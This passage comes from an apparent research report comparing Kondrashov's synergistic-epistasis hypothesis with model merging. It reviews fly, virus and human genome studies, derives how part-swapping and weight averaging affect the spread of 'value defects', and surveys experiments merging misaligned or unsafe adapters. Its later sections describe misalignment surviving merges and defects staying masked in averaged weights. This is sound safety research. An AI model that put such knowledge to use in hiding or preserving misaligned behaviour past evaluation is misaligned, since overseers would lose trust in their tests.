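Other experiments of this period let mutations accumulate over many generations and checked whether fitness fell faster as they did. In *Accelerated inbreeding depression suggests synergistic epistasis for deleterious mutations in Drosophila melanogaster*, Domínguez-García, García and colleagues (2019) list ten papers on accumulated mutations that found some evidence of synergy and eleven that found none or had variable results. One paper is on both lists. Elena and Lenski's paper is on the first list, although the average interaction they found was close to zero, so a count of papers is not much of a guide.

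De Visser's own experiments used a single-celled alga, *Chlamydomonas*, and a black mould, *Aspergillus niger*. In the alga he measured how sex and harmful mutations affect fitness and tried a new test for synergy. In the mould he estimated the harmful mutation rate and studied how genetic markers that affect fitness interact. He also argued from evidence in plants and fungi that synergy occurs. More than twenty years later, *ΦX174 Attenuation by Whole-Genome Codon Deoptimization* (Van Leuven, Ederer and colleagues, 2020) still described the findings on pairs and triples of harmful mutations as mixed, with antagonism probably the most common result.

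Van Leuven and colleagues studied ΦX174, a virus of *E. coli* with eleven genes. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, and they rewrote stretches of the viral genes in ways that the bacterium rarely uses. This leaves the proteins unchanged but often slows the virus's growth. They then combined the altered stretches within each gene in every possible way. They measured fitness in doublings per hour, which is already a logarithmic scale, so effects that add up on it do not count as interactions in the sense used here.

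Van Leuven and colleagues could analyse three genes, and the effects combined differently in each. In gene F, the effects roughly added up. In gene H, each of three altered stretches was almost harmless alone, but the virus with all three grew far more slowly. One stretch slowed growth by about one doubling per hour in some combinations and about eight in others. In gene A, several viruses with two altered stretches grew as slowly as those with three or four, which is strong antagonism. Only the result for gene A is reasonably secure, because the data for F and H were too sparse to rule out any of the models they compared.

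If the pattern in gene H is real, an experimenter who looked for interactions only among changes that do visible harm on their own would have missed a very damaging combination of individually harmless stretches. The same could happen with value defects that are too weak to detect individually.

The contrast between A and H also has a plausible general explanation. A second mutation in a gene may do nothing because the first has already broken the gene, or it may do a lot because the first has used up a safety margin. Ragsdale (2022), in *Local fitness and epistatic effects lead to distinct patterns of linkage disequilibrium*, cites a 2006 experiment in which Bershtein and colleagues found the second pattern, synergy, within an antibiotic-resistance gene in *E. coli*.

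### Inbreeding flies

Laboratory mutations may not be typical of natural ones, because selection in nature may already have removed the combinations that interact most. Domínguez-García and colleagues therefore studied fruit flies descended from wild ones caught in two wine cellars in north-western Spain.

Many harmful mutations do little damage in a fly with only one copy, because the fly also has a normal copy of the gene from its other parent. Mating brothers with sisters produces flies with two copies of the same mutation, which exposes its full effect. The expected number of exposed mutations rises in proportion to the inbreeding coefficient F, the chance that a fly's two copies of a gene descend from a single ancestral copy. As F rises, log fitness should fall in a straight line if mutations do not interact, and at an increasing rate if there is synergy.

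Domínguez-García and colleagues began with 50 lines of flies from one cellar and 68 from the other. They mated brothers with sisters for five or six generations and compared the number of pupae per couple with that of outbred flies. The decline accelerated on the log scale, where a curve fitted significantly better than a straight line when they pooled the two experiments (P = 0.010). The difference in fit just missed significance in each experiment alone (P = 0.058 and 0.055).

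This result depends heavily on how the lines that died out are treated. The analysis used only the lines that survived to the last generation, 22 in the first experiment and 23 in the second. There is a good reason to exclude the others, because lines close to extinction have low fitness, which pulls down the averages for the early generations and can hide an acceleration. But when Domínguez-García and colleagues included every line, only one of the comparisons between a curve and a straight line was significant, and the decline in the second experiment became straight on the log scale.

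Using only the surviving lines may also make a steady decline look as if it accelerates. A line had to reproduce well enough in each early generation to reach the last one, but nothing after its final measurement could exclude it. This selection therefore probably raises the early averages more than the last one, which would make the final drop look steeper.

The size of the bend is another reason for caution. Domínguez-García and colleagues simulated their experiments, and models with mild synergy gave almost straight lines. The model that matched the flies had very strong synergy. In a fly with three exposed mutations, each mutation did three times its normal damage to log fitness. Elena and Lenski could hardly have missed an effect that strong in bacteria with three mutations. Either synergy is very different in flies and bacteria, or something besides synergy helped to produce the bend.

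### Counting harmful mutations in natural populations

In *Negative selection in humans and fruit flies involves synergistic epistasis* (2017), Sohail, Vakhrusheva and colleagues, including Kondrashov, found a way to test for synergy without measuring fitness. They looked in genomes for the negative linkage disequilibrium that synergistic selection should leave.

Their statistic starts with a count of the rare, probably harmful variants in each individual's genome. If Xᵢ is the number at site i, the variance of the total count across the population is

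Var(ΣXᵢ) = ΣVar(Xᵢ) + 2ΣCov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

where the last sum runs over all pairs of sites. The covariances measure linkage disequilibrium. If variants occur independently, the covariances are zero and the variance of the total equals the sum of the variances at the separate sites. Sohail and colleagues divided the actual variance by this sum. Synergy should push the ratio below 1, because it makes individuals with unusually many harmful variants rarer than chance would. Antagonism should push it above 1.

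They calculated the ratio for three classes of variant. Loss-of-function variants usually disable a gene. Missense variants change one building block of a protein, and synonymous variants leave the protein unchanged, so they are mostly harmless.

| Population | Individuals | Average number of rare loss-of-function variants | Ratio, loss-of-function | Ratio, missense | Ratio, synonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
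| Dutch, population study | 495 | 2.58 | 0.930 | 2.08 | 1.68 |
| European ancestry, Alzheimer's study | 714 | 3.26 | 0.930 | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| Dutch, controls in a nerve-disease study | 601 | 2.83 | 0.996 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Zambian fruit flies | 191 | 12.81 | 0.929 | 18.5 | 57.5 |

Ratios far above 1 mostly reflect population structure. People from one region may carry more rare variants than people from another, and sequencing DNA in separate batches can have a similar effect. Loss-of-function variants had ratios slightly below 1. In the first Dutch sample, their variance was about 2.4, compared with about 2.6 expected by chance. The ratio for missense variants in the same sample fell to 0.94 when Sohail and colleagues counted only those in genes where damage is especially harmful.

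These figures give a rough estimate of ε. For sites on different chromosomes, mating halves the linkage disequilibrium each generation while selection renews it, so the linkage disequilibrium per pair of variants should settle at about ε. On this reading, ε averages about −0.03 in the first Dutch sample and −0.005 in the flies. An average of −0.03 would mean that two loss-of-function variants together typically leave fitness 3% lower than their separate effects predict.

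Synergy this widespread would help explain how humans tolerate their mutational load. Sohail and colleagues estimate that each newborn has at least seven new harmful mutations, because a newborn has about 70 new mutations and about a tenth of the human genome is under selection. Bergen cites a much lower figure of 2.2. If seven mutations arose per birth and did not interact, average fitness would be about 0.1% of the mutation-free level. Synergy could resolve this problem even if it affected only individuals with far fewer or far more mutations than anyone now has. Peck and colleagues described a similar case, in which the harm begins at a threshold that everyone has already passed. Sohail and colleagues make the stronger argument that their ratios indicate synergy among the genomes that people and flies actually have.

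Another possible explanation for their ratios is Hill–Robertson interference, which also produces negative linkage disequilibrium. Garcia and Lohmueller (2021), in *Negative linkage disequilibrium between amino acid changing variants*, found that in humans, protein-changing variants occur together on the same copy of a chromosome less often than matched synonymous variants. They reproduced this pattern in simulations without synergy, among mutations less than 10,000 DNA letters apart. But Sohail and colleagues traced most of their signal to variants on different chromosomes or far apart on the same one, where interference should be negligible. Ragsdale's calculations also suggest that interference is strongest among slightly harmful mutations. Very harmful ones are usually too rare to interfere with each other. Interference is therefore a good explanation of what Garcia and Lohmueller found,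 but not of a shortage of people with many loss-of-function variants.

Sohail and colleagues also considered stabilising selection, which favours intermediate values of a trait over both extremes and narrows the spread of mutation counts too. But they argued that a variant that disables a gene is probably harmful whatever else is in the genome.

Sandler, Wright and Agrawal (2021), in *Patterns and Causes of Signed Linkage Disequilibria in Flies and Plants*, raised a more serious problem, concerning the standard of comparison. Sohail and colleagues obtained very small P values (0.0003 for humans and about 0.00001 for flies) by testing whether loss-of-function variants had lower ratios than synonymous variants of the same frequency. But migration could produce this difference without synergy. Migrants bring groups of variants into a population together. The harmless ones can persist and remain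 associated for a long time, whereas selection soon removes the harmful ones. In simulations where mutations did not interact, Sandler and colleagues found that mixing between populations gave harmless variants a much more positive linkage disequilibrium than harmful ones.

They therefore tested whether the linkage disequilibrium of loss-of-function variants differed from zero. They repeatedly shuffled the variants among the same Zambian flies to see how much disequilibrium arises by chance. The real value was well within the range produced by chance (P = 0.386). The same test on 176 plants of *Capsella grandiflora*, a relative of shepherd's purse, also gave a value within the chance range (P = 0.996).

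A simple calculation supports Sandler and colleagues. If rare variants are independent, the variance ratio should vary around 1 with a standard error of about √(2/N), where N is the number of individuals. This is 0.06 for 495 people and 0.10 for 191 flies. None of the four loss-of-function ratios in the table is as much as 1.5 standard errors below 1, and the second Dutch sample shows almost no effect. It would take about 3,700 people for a ratio of 0.93 to be three standard errors below 1. The small P values therefore depend mainly on the comparison with other variants, the step they dispute.

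Their result does not rule out synergy either. They note that recombination destroys associations between distant sites so quickly that even if synergy is common, it might leave too little disequilibrium to detect.

An average over all pairs may hide differences between them, as in the *E. coli* experiment. Sandler and colleagues looked separately at genes that work in the same metabolic or signalling network. In the flies, the more disruptive missense variants in these genes had more negative disequilibrium than those in randomly assembled networks (P = 0.008), which is what synergy concentrated within networks would produce. But synonymous variants, which synergy should not affect directly, showed the same tendency (P = 0.006), possibly because selection removes stretches of immigrant DNA that contain both kinds of variant. The plants showed no such effect.

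The signs of antagonism within genes are somewhat clearer. In both species, loss-of-function variants less than 100 DNA letters apart tended to occur together, although there were few such pairs. Sandler and colleagues think this is because a second variant does little further harm to a gene that the first has already disabled. Ragsdale found that human missense variants also tend to occur together when they lie in the same conserved part of a protein, but not otherwise. He suggests that the cause is either antagonism or mutations that compensate for each other.

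Other processes may also affect these patterns. *The effects of hitchhiking and repulsion of deleterious alleles on linkage disequilibrium* (Weissman, Lohmueller and Garud, 2026) simulated a beneficial mutation that carries nearby harmful ones with it as it spreads. This makes harmful mutations occur together more often, but interference reduces this effect, and the net result depends on where the mutations are. The sign of linkage disequilibrium alone is weak evidence about how mutations interact.

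### When sex changes the interactions

The interactions between mutations can change, though we have treated them as fixed so far. They depend on how an organism works, which can evolve, and sex may affect how it evolves. Simulated organisms make this easier to study because researchers can run thousands of generations and test any mutation they like.

In 1999 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues tested how mutations combine in computer programs that copied themselves without sex. Mutations were usually antagonistic, meaning they did less harm together than their separate effects predicted, and this was especially true in the more complex programs.

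Ricardo Azevedo and colleagues added sex to a different kind of simulated organism in 2006. *An Evolving Genetic Architecture Interacts with Hill–Robertson Interference* (Whitlock, Peck and colleagues, 2016) later used the same model. Each organism is a network of genes that switch one another on and off, represented by a table of numbers. A program repeatedly applies the table to a starting pattern of active genes. If the pattern has not settled after 100 steps, the organism dies. Otherwise, its fitness depends on how close the final pattern is to an ideal one. Mutations change single numbers in the table. Each row stands for one gene, and a sexual offspring inherits each row whole from one parent or the other, as in a part-swapping merge. The modellers do not set how mutations interact, so these interactions can evolve.

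Azevedo and colleagues found that sexual populations evolved synergy between harmful mutations. These populations evolved a lower rate of harmful mutations, because more of their mutations had no effect. Recombination also did less damage to their offspring. Kondrashov's condition might therefore be partly a consequence of sex. If so, it could help explain why sex persists, but not how it began.

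However, synergy may not explain the advantage of sex even in these networks. Whitlock and colleagues found that sexual populations ended up fitter than asexual ones regardless of population size, and that genes for sex could spread through asexual populations, more easily in large ones. They attributed both advantages to a lower rate of harmful mutations and less damage from recombination. Interference also contributed, because it made selection in asexual populations less effective at lowering the rate of harmful mutations.

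Desai, Weissman and Feldman (2007), in *Evolution can favor antagonistic epistasis*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how interactions evolve. They found that when there is recombination, selection favours genes that make harmful mutations interact less synergistically or more antagonistically, because these genes immediately protect individuals that carry several mutations. Such genes can spread even though antagonism may increase a sexual population's mutational load in the long run. They therefore doubted that synergy is widespread in nature.

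The two results may be compatible, because they concern different ways of protecting an organism from mutations. Suppose that either of two mutations alone reduces fitness by 10% and both together reduce it by 19%, so they do not interact. If a change in the network halves the reduction from each single mutation to 5% but leaves the joint reduction at 19%, the mutations become synergistic. If a different change leaves the single reductions at 10% but lowers the joint reduction to 12%, they become antagonistic. Azevedo's networks seem to have evolved mainly in the first way, while Desai and colleagues modelled the second. Which is more common in real organisms probably depends on which kinds of protective mutation arise.

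Most AI models have no long history of recombination, so neither process is likely to have shaped how their defects interact. Training may make a model robust to some changes in its weights for other reasons, and it could produce either pattern.

### How far biologists accept the hypothesis

In 1996 de Visser reported some consensus that the two most plausible explanations of a short-term advantage for sex were Kondrashov's hypothesis and the idea that sex helps hosts keep up with fast-evolving parasites. Twenty years later, Whitlock and colleagues accepted that there was evidence for both mechanisms in particular populations. But they said the prevailing view among biologists was that the necessary conditions were too restrictive to explain why sex is so common, and that interference seemed to work much more broadly.

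The tests described here mostly support this verdict. Researchers who combined known mutations usually found both synergy and antagonism, and the average interaction was near zero. The two results most favourable to synergy each depend on a disputable choice in the analysis. The result from inbred flies depends on which lines are included, and the result from counts of loss-of-function variants depends on which variants are compared. In simulations, sex can produce synergy, but theory suggests that it can also produce antagonism.

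Strong synergy among harmful mutations in general therefore looks unlikely. Weak average synergy is still possible, and the methods used so far would often miss it. Even weak synergy could give sex a considerable advantage in a species with a high mutation rate. The biological results give no good reason to assume synergy among value defects before measuring it. They do suggest looking separately at defects that damage the same mechanism, since a second defect may do little further harm if the mechanism has already failed, but a great deal if it was barely working.

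## What different kinds of merging do to a population's defects

Kondrashov's hypothesis requires both synergy and recombination that restores the spread in mutation counts that synergistic selection narrows. Recombination does this in organisms because a child inherits each gene whole or not at all. Models can inherit in other ways, so merging may not restore the spread.

### The variance among offspring

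This derivation is original to this report, though each step is simple. Suppose the number of value defects per model in a large population has mean m and variance V. Suppose also that each defect is rare enough that two unrelated parents have none in common, and let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of defects in the two parents.

Take a part-swapping merge first, and suppose that each defect reaches the child whole with probability one half, independently of the others. For a given pair of parents, the child's expected number of defects is (n₁ + n₂)/2. The variance around it is (n₁ + n₂)/4, because each coin toss contributes a quarter, and over all pairs this averages m/2. The expected number also differs from pair to pair, with variance V/2. Adding the two,

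variance with part-swapping = (V + m)/2

In a plain weight average, the child gets every defect of both parents at a dose of 0.5. Its total dose, the sum over all its defects, is exactly (n₁ + n₂)/2. There are no coin tosses, so

variance with averaging = V/2

With m = 10 and V = 6, part-swapping gives 8 and averaging gives 3.

Splitting V into two components explains the difference. The first is the variance V would have if defects occurred independently, which is about equal to the mean of 10. The second is negative linkage disequilibrium, which synergy produces and which lowers V by 4. Both kinds of merging halve this reduction to 2. Part-swapping leaves the first component at 10, so V becomes 10 − 2 = 8. Averaging halves the first component to 5, because it replaces a few models that have a defect at full strength with twice as many that have it at half strength, so V becomes 5 − 2 =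 3.

| How each child is made | Average total dose | Variance after one round | Variance after five rounds, no selection | Dose removed by selection after round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of one parent | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Part-swapping | 10 | 8 | 9.9 | 0.8 |
| Average, weighted 70/30 | 10 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Plain average | 10 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The last column assumes that each extra unit of dose lowers log fitness by 0.1, so by the earlier rule, selection removes an amount of dose equal to 0.1 times the variance. Selection removes half as much under averaging as under simple copying. Adding both parents' task vectors at full strength is no remedy, because it raises the variance to 12 only by giving every child all the defects of both parents, 20 on average.

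The part-swapping result has a standard counterpart in genetics, the infinitesimal model, which describes traits affected by very many genes. *Evolutionary dynamics of complex traits in sexual populations* (2020) gives the model's classical form, in which a child's trait is the average of its parents' traits plus a random deviation with variance σ²/2. If σ² is 10, the variance without linkage disequilibrium, then σ²/2 is the m/2 in the derivation. Barton (2022), in *The infinitesimal model with dominance*, stresses that the random deviation does not depend on the parents' trait values. Two parents of identical merit can therefore have very unequal children, whereas two such models have only one plain average.

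Averaging nevertheless looks better in the first generation. Suppose log fitness falls with the square of total dose, as in the synergistic example with U = 1 where a sexual population carried ten mutations. The average loss of log fitness is 0.53 before merging, 0.54 after part-swapping and 0.515 after averaging. A developer who compared first-generation children would choose averaging, which would leave little variation for selection to act on.

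New defects keep some variance in an averaging population. If U of them arrive at random in each generation, the variance settles near 2U, because merging halves it and mutation adds U back. With U = 1, selection can then remove defects as fast as they arrive only when one more unit of dose lowers log fitness by 0.5. On the same fitness curve, that happens at a total dose of about 50, compared with 10 under part-swapping. The loss of log fitness is 12.5, compared with 0.5 under part-swapping and only 1 in an asexual population.

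This assumes that ten defects at a tenth of full strength do as much harm as one at full strength, which may well be false. If weakened defects have no effect, a population merged by averaging would behave well while defects accumulated in its weights. Selection could not remove these defects because they would be masked.

### Jenkin's objection

Many biologists before Mendel accepted the theory of blending inheritance, which has the same effect on variance as the averaging described above. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that under blending a rare favourable variant would lose half its effect at every cross, and would be diluted away before selection could establish it. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, derives the general result that blending divides a trait's standard deviation by √2 in each generation, which halves its variance. Mendel's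 discovery that hereditary factors are passed on intact resolved the problem.

Gilestro argues that Jenkin's objection to blending inheritance applies again when models are averaged, and that blending is the right baseline for judging any merge. If only one of N parents has an update, the average contains it at 1/N of its strength. Gilestro adds that later work faulted Jenkin's calculation, because recurrent mutation can keep supplying a variant even under blending.

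Gilestro's inheritance model suggests that blending would not usefully remove bad variants, even though Jenkin worried that it would lose good ones. The model treats what an AI system knows as a list of items, each with a probability of appearing in its output. A child learns from n samples, drawn either from one parent chosen at random or from the average of all N parents' distributions. An item's expected share in the child is the same either way, however many parents there are.

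Gilestro proves that a rare item's chance of survival is also nearly the same whether the child learns from one random parent or from the average of all the parents. Suppose one of four parents produces an item once in a thousand outputs, and the child sees 100 samples. If the samples come from one random parent, the child has a one in four chance of getting the right parent and then a 9.5% chance of seeing the item, or 2.4% overall. If they come from the average, the item appears once in four thousand outputs, and the child has a 2.5% chance of seeing it. The chances are close because averaging makes the item four times as likely to be available but a quarter as common.

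The two methods differ for common items. If the parent produces the item in 5% of its outputs, the child has a 25% chance of seeing it when learning from a random parent and a 72% chance when learning from the average. Gilestro counts this as an advantage of averaging because he wants to preserve skills. It is a drawback when the item is a defect, because choosing a parent at random leaves three in four children free of the defect, while averaging leaves only about one in four free of it.

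The proposition concerns children trained on their parents' outputs. It applies to weight averaging only by analogy, as Gilestro says, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. His experiments on language models test dilution more directly. He trained adapters for separate families of tasks and compared averaging them with routing, which keeps every adapter intact and sends each question to the one trained for it. On hard tasks with a model of 7 billion parameters, averaging scored 0.41, no better than the best single adapter, while routing scored 0.50 and did better than averaging in all three training runs. With a different base model of 1.7 billion parameters, averaging scored 0.17 and routing scored 0.33.

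On easy tasks, the averaged 7-billion-parameter model lost no performance. The base model could nearly do these tasks already, so a weakened adapter was enough. Merging three adapters sometimes produced a model better than any of them, scoring 0.87 against 0.81 for the best specialist at the same size. A learned change can evidently keep working at a third of its original strength if the base model is already close to the behaviour. The same may be true of a value defect, in which case averaging would not even mask it.

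Routing is the best of these methods for skills, but it is not recombination in Kondrashov's sense because it makes no new combinations. A routed collection keeps every member's defects at full strength, and a defect can appear whenever a question goes to a member that has it.

### Breeding many candidates and keeping the best

A developer can make many children from the same two parents, test them all and discard most, which few animals can do. The benefit depends on how much the children differ. Suppose each parent carries ten defects. Part-swapped children have between 0 and 20, and the best of 20 children has 5.9 on average. Weighted averages all have a total dose of ten, whatever the mixing ratio. Searching over mixing ratios can find a better combination of skills, but it cannot lower the total dose below the cleaner parent's, which is eight if the parents have eight and twelve defects.

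Keeping the best child is a form of truncation selection, so it can create synergy by itself if the test ranks children by their defects.

Gilestro calls this directed recombination. He studied it on rugged fitness landscapes, where the value of one trait depends on which others accompany it. Two well-adapted parents can have children worse than either there, because blind recombination breaks up combinations that worked. A population should recombine less when its traits depend more on one another. In his simulations, breeding many children and keeping the best recovered the gain on every landscape where blind recombination had lost it. He also simulated a population of 60 agents with 12 sites each for 80 generations. The agents got stuck on inferior solutions without recombination, and converged too early on a worse answer without a mechanism to preserve diversity.

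With language models, directed recombination beat a merge with preset weights in every training run on hard tasks, including one where the preset merge failed badly. The candidates in these experiments were averages with different mixing weights, so the result shows the value of screening but provides little evidence about inheriting parts intact.

Evolutionary merging systems automate the procedure. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes one called M2N2. It keeps an archive of models and repeatedly picks two to merge, along with a random split point in the list of weights and a random mixing ratio. The parents' weights are mixed in that ratio before the split point and in the reverse ratio after it. The child joins the archive if it outperforms the worst model there.

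M2N2's merges lie between blending and part-swapping. With a mixing ratio of 1, the child takes each side of the split whole from one parent, and with a ratio of 0.5 it is a plain average of the two. If the mixing is linear, the split is in the middle and the defects are scattered evenly, the example population's variance becomes 8 at a ratio of 1, 6.2 at 0.9 and 3 at 0.5. If the ratio is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the variance is 4.7, whereas copying the models would keep it at 6. Most such merges are therefore closer to blending than to part-swapping.

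Abrantes and colleagues did find that merging used up diversity. They combined a mathematics model with a model trained to shop on websites. With a plain genetic algorithm, which has no mechanism to preserve diversity, the whole archive collapsed onto one solution. In M2N2, models compete for each test question, so a model gains more from questions few others can answer. M2N2 also selects second parents that do well where the first does badly. Its best merges averaged 63.5 on the two tests, compared with 60.1 for the genetic algorithm and 61.2 for M2N2 without split points. The mathematics score still fell from 74 in the specialist to 40 in the merge.

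In another experiment, they merged image generators and selected among the results using only Japanese captions, yet the final model could still follow English ones. A trait can therefore survive many rounds of merging and selection without being tested for. This helps preserve useful skills, but it may also preserve defects, since nothing suggests that they are different.

*Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate mixing ratio for every tensor, or block of weights. Its main model scored 86.9% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 86.2% for the better parent. The system mostly evolves the recipe, a list of 14 numbers that controls how two fixed parents mix, though the paper also includes some second-generation merges. This kind of search can find a good child, but it does not by itself maintain a population in which defects arise, recombine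 and disappear.

Most of the computation goes into testing. Crisostomi reports a method that reduces this by a factor of up to 50 by estimating a candidate's ability from a smaller set of questions. That should work well for mathematics, but a defect that shows in one answer out of a hundred would be easy to miss with fewer questions.

### Whether a network has sites

The case for part-swapping depends on each defect sitting in one part of the network and moving with that part. Genes have places on chromosomes, but a defect might be a slight shift in nearly all of a network's weights, because training adjusts billions of them at once.

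The derivation can show how much this matters. Suppose that each defect consists of k equal pieces in different layers, and that the child inherits each layer independently. A defect then arrives at a dose between 0 and 1, usually near the middle, and the variance of total dose is approximately

V/2 + m/(2k)

With m = 10 and V = 6, this variance is 8 for k = 1, 5.5 for k = 2 and 4 for k = 5. Splitting each defect between just two independently inherited layers is enough to bring the variance below the parents' 6. If each defect is spread evenly over all 32 layers of a model, the variance is 3.2, and part-swapping is almost equivalent to averaging.

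Taking larger blocks of layers from each parent helps. If defects are scattered evenly, taking the lower layers from one parent and the upper layers from the other gives a variance of 8. A child will also usually inherit a defect whole if it is spread over a few neighbouring layers. The boundary between blocks has to move from one generation to the next, as it does in M2N2, or defects in the same block will never separate.

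There is some encouraging evidence that defects have specific sites in a model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They identified the attention heads (small units that move information between words) that contributed most to broad misalignment, then replaced the outputs of the top five in each model with those of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect.

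These heads all lie between the 18th and 23rd of the model's 36 layers, so a merge that took all of those layers from one parent would transfer the heads together. But between a quarter and three-fifths of the misalignment remained after the replacement, and the test used only nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir also replaced the heads' outputs, not their weights. In a real merge, layers from the other parent would alter the heads' inputs.

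*BLOCK-EM* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that defects have fixed places. It describes fine-tuning a model on financial data while penalising the features associated with misalignment at layer 20. With enough training, the misalignment came back, at about 32%. Restoring the original model's activity in earlier layers reduced the misalignment more than doing so at layer 20 or later, so training seems to have produced the same behaviour by another route. A defect's location may therefore depend on how it arose, whereas the gene for a given enzyme is normally in the same place in every member of a species.

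Layer swapping, the most common form of part-swapping in research, was first used to combine skills. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) builds a child model from the top and bottom layers of a model trained on a language and the middle layers of one trained on mathematics. Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, tested how well this division holds. Training on mathematics raised the average score of four models from 78.4% to 80.1%. Resetting the outer layers to their original weights lowered the average to 79.8%, while resetting the middle layers lowered it to 78.9%. Most of the gain came from the middle layers, as they expected, but the gains are too small to conclude much more.

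Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, come closest to a test on values. They trained one model on English safety examples and others on Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, which made those other models less safe. They then merged the safety model with each of the others, taking each layer from whichever parent had changed it more, relative to that parent's other layers, and averaging the layers that both had changed about equally. For merges based on Llama 3.1, a judge model rated 31.4% of answers to harmful requests as unsafe, compared with 34.9% for merges made by task arithmetic and 53.9% for the unmerged models trained on the four languages.

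Swapping passed on safety training almost intact in some merges and diluted it in others. In Korean, it closed 98% of the safety gap between the language model and the safety model. It closed 94% in Telugu, 63% in Bengali and only 39% in Swahili, where task arithmetic did better. These differences between languages are uncertain because the judge agreed with human raters only 77% of the time, and least often in Swahili.

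Swapping parts between two parents does not remove a defect, even one with a definite site, if both parents have it there. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three of Haseeb and Tahir's models. Moving the outputs of these three heads from one misaligned model to another restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on which answers the model preferred. Swapping the part that contains these heads between a medical and a financial model would replace one version of the defect with another. In the derivation, a defect that both parents share adds nothing to the m/2 term, because every child inherits it.

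Other defects may be more distinct. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) compared the internal directions associated with misalignment after training on different datasets, and found them specific to each domain. But these directions are patterns of activity, and different patterns can depend on the same layers.

Gilestro instead defines a site by function. His unit of inheritance is a convention, a way of answering a class of questions. Two conventions for the same questions are like two versions of one gene, because a model can follow only one at a time. A convention that conflicts with nothing occupies a new site. This definition works well for deciding whether two defects are distinct. It doesn't help with part-swapping, which exchanges pieces of the network and can separate two conventions only if they are stored in different pieces.

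Developers could also create sites deliberately. If they put each round of fine-tuning in its own adapter, and each child model inherited an adapter either whole or not at all, every defect would stay with the adapter that introduced it. The usual practice of continuing to train one adapter instead puts the defects from every round in the same weights.

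## Experiments that merge misaligned or conflicting models

Shin and Hwang swapped layers, but most other researchers who have merged models with bad values have averaged weights or added task vectors. Their experiments show how a defect behaves at reduced strength and what happens when a second defect is added. They provide little evidence about merged models that inherit a defect whole or not at all.

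### One unsafe parent

The early worry was that a single unsafe parent could ruin a merge. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, merged general-purpose chat models, which usually refuse harmful requests, with specialists in science, mathematics or medicine, which refuse less often. They gave each model 1,733 harmful prompts and had another model, Llama Guard 2, judge whether the answers were safe. An evolutionary search chose the mixing weights. One version of the search looked only for skill in the specialists' subjects, and another also rewarded refusals. These are the results for TIES merges, as percentages of safe answers:

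| Parents | Each parent | Average of parents | Merge, search for skill | Merge, search for skill and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | 91.5, 64.8 | 78.2 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3, OpenBioLLM | 97.9, 48.3 | 73.1 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | 91.6, 80.0, 65.0 | 78.9 | 49.1 | 76.6 |

The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", fits only some of these merges. When the search did not take safety into account, the two merges based on Mistral were less safe than any of their parents, but the Llama merge was safer than its parents' average. Rewarding refusals raised safety by 16 to 28 points in these merges and also raised accuracy slightly. So the search had been optimising the wrong thing, and skill and safety did not really conflict. The search's practice questions also contributed to the problem, because the models had written them. With real exam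 questions, the Llama merge chosen for skill alone gave 89.7% safe answers instead of 79.8%.

Later work showed that a merge could be safe without any search. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) introduced MergeAlign, which adds two task vectors to a base model at full strength (a weight of 1), one from a specialist model and one from the base model's chat-tuned version. With Llama 3 and a medical specialist, the share of safe answers to one set of harmful prompts rose from 67.8% in the specialist to 99.7% in the merged model. On a second set, written to provoke bad answers, it rose from 29.7% to 98.3%. Average scores on medical tests hardly changed. Weights below 1 worked less well. With a Qwen mathematics model, the merge lost both safety and mathematical skill.

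The medical specialist probably had no value defect for merging to remove. The Llama 3 base model, which has no chat tuning, gave 70.9% and 22.6% safe answers on the two sets, so medical training had little effect on safety. The specialist had never had safety training, and MergeAlign supplied it.

Merging can dilute good traits as well as bad ones. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports merges of chat models with their own base models that lowered safety on a test of toxic text to about the base model's level. It argues that such a merge must be at least as safe as the base. That may hold for those pairs, but the Mistral merges show that a merge can be less safe than all of its parents.

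### Merging two misaligned adapters

Zhou and Rodolà worked with defects that training had clearly added. They used the medical and financial adapters described earlier, on two base models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured each adapter's narrow harm (bad answers in its own subject) separately from its broad misalignment. They merged adapters by the rule

merged change = (1 − λ) × first adapter + λ × partner

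so the first adapter's dose is 1 − λ. The partner was either the other misaligned adapter or a benign one trained on an unrelated task. They rescaled the benign partner so that its changes were as large as the first adapter's in every module, a step called norm-matching.

The table shows the broad misalignment that remained after merging, as a percentage of a baseline. For merges with a benign partner, the baseline is the medical adapter's own rate. For merges with the financial partner, it is the average of the two parents' rates, weighted by their shares in the merge.

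| Dose of the medical adapter | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, financial partner | 89% | 91% | 84% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 51% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, financial partner | 92% | 86% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 30% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

Merging two misaligned adapters kept nearly all of the broad misalignment at every ratio, but merging a misaligned adapter with a benign one at equal weights removed almost all of it.

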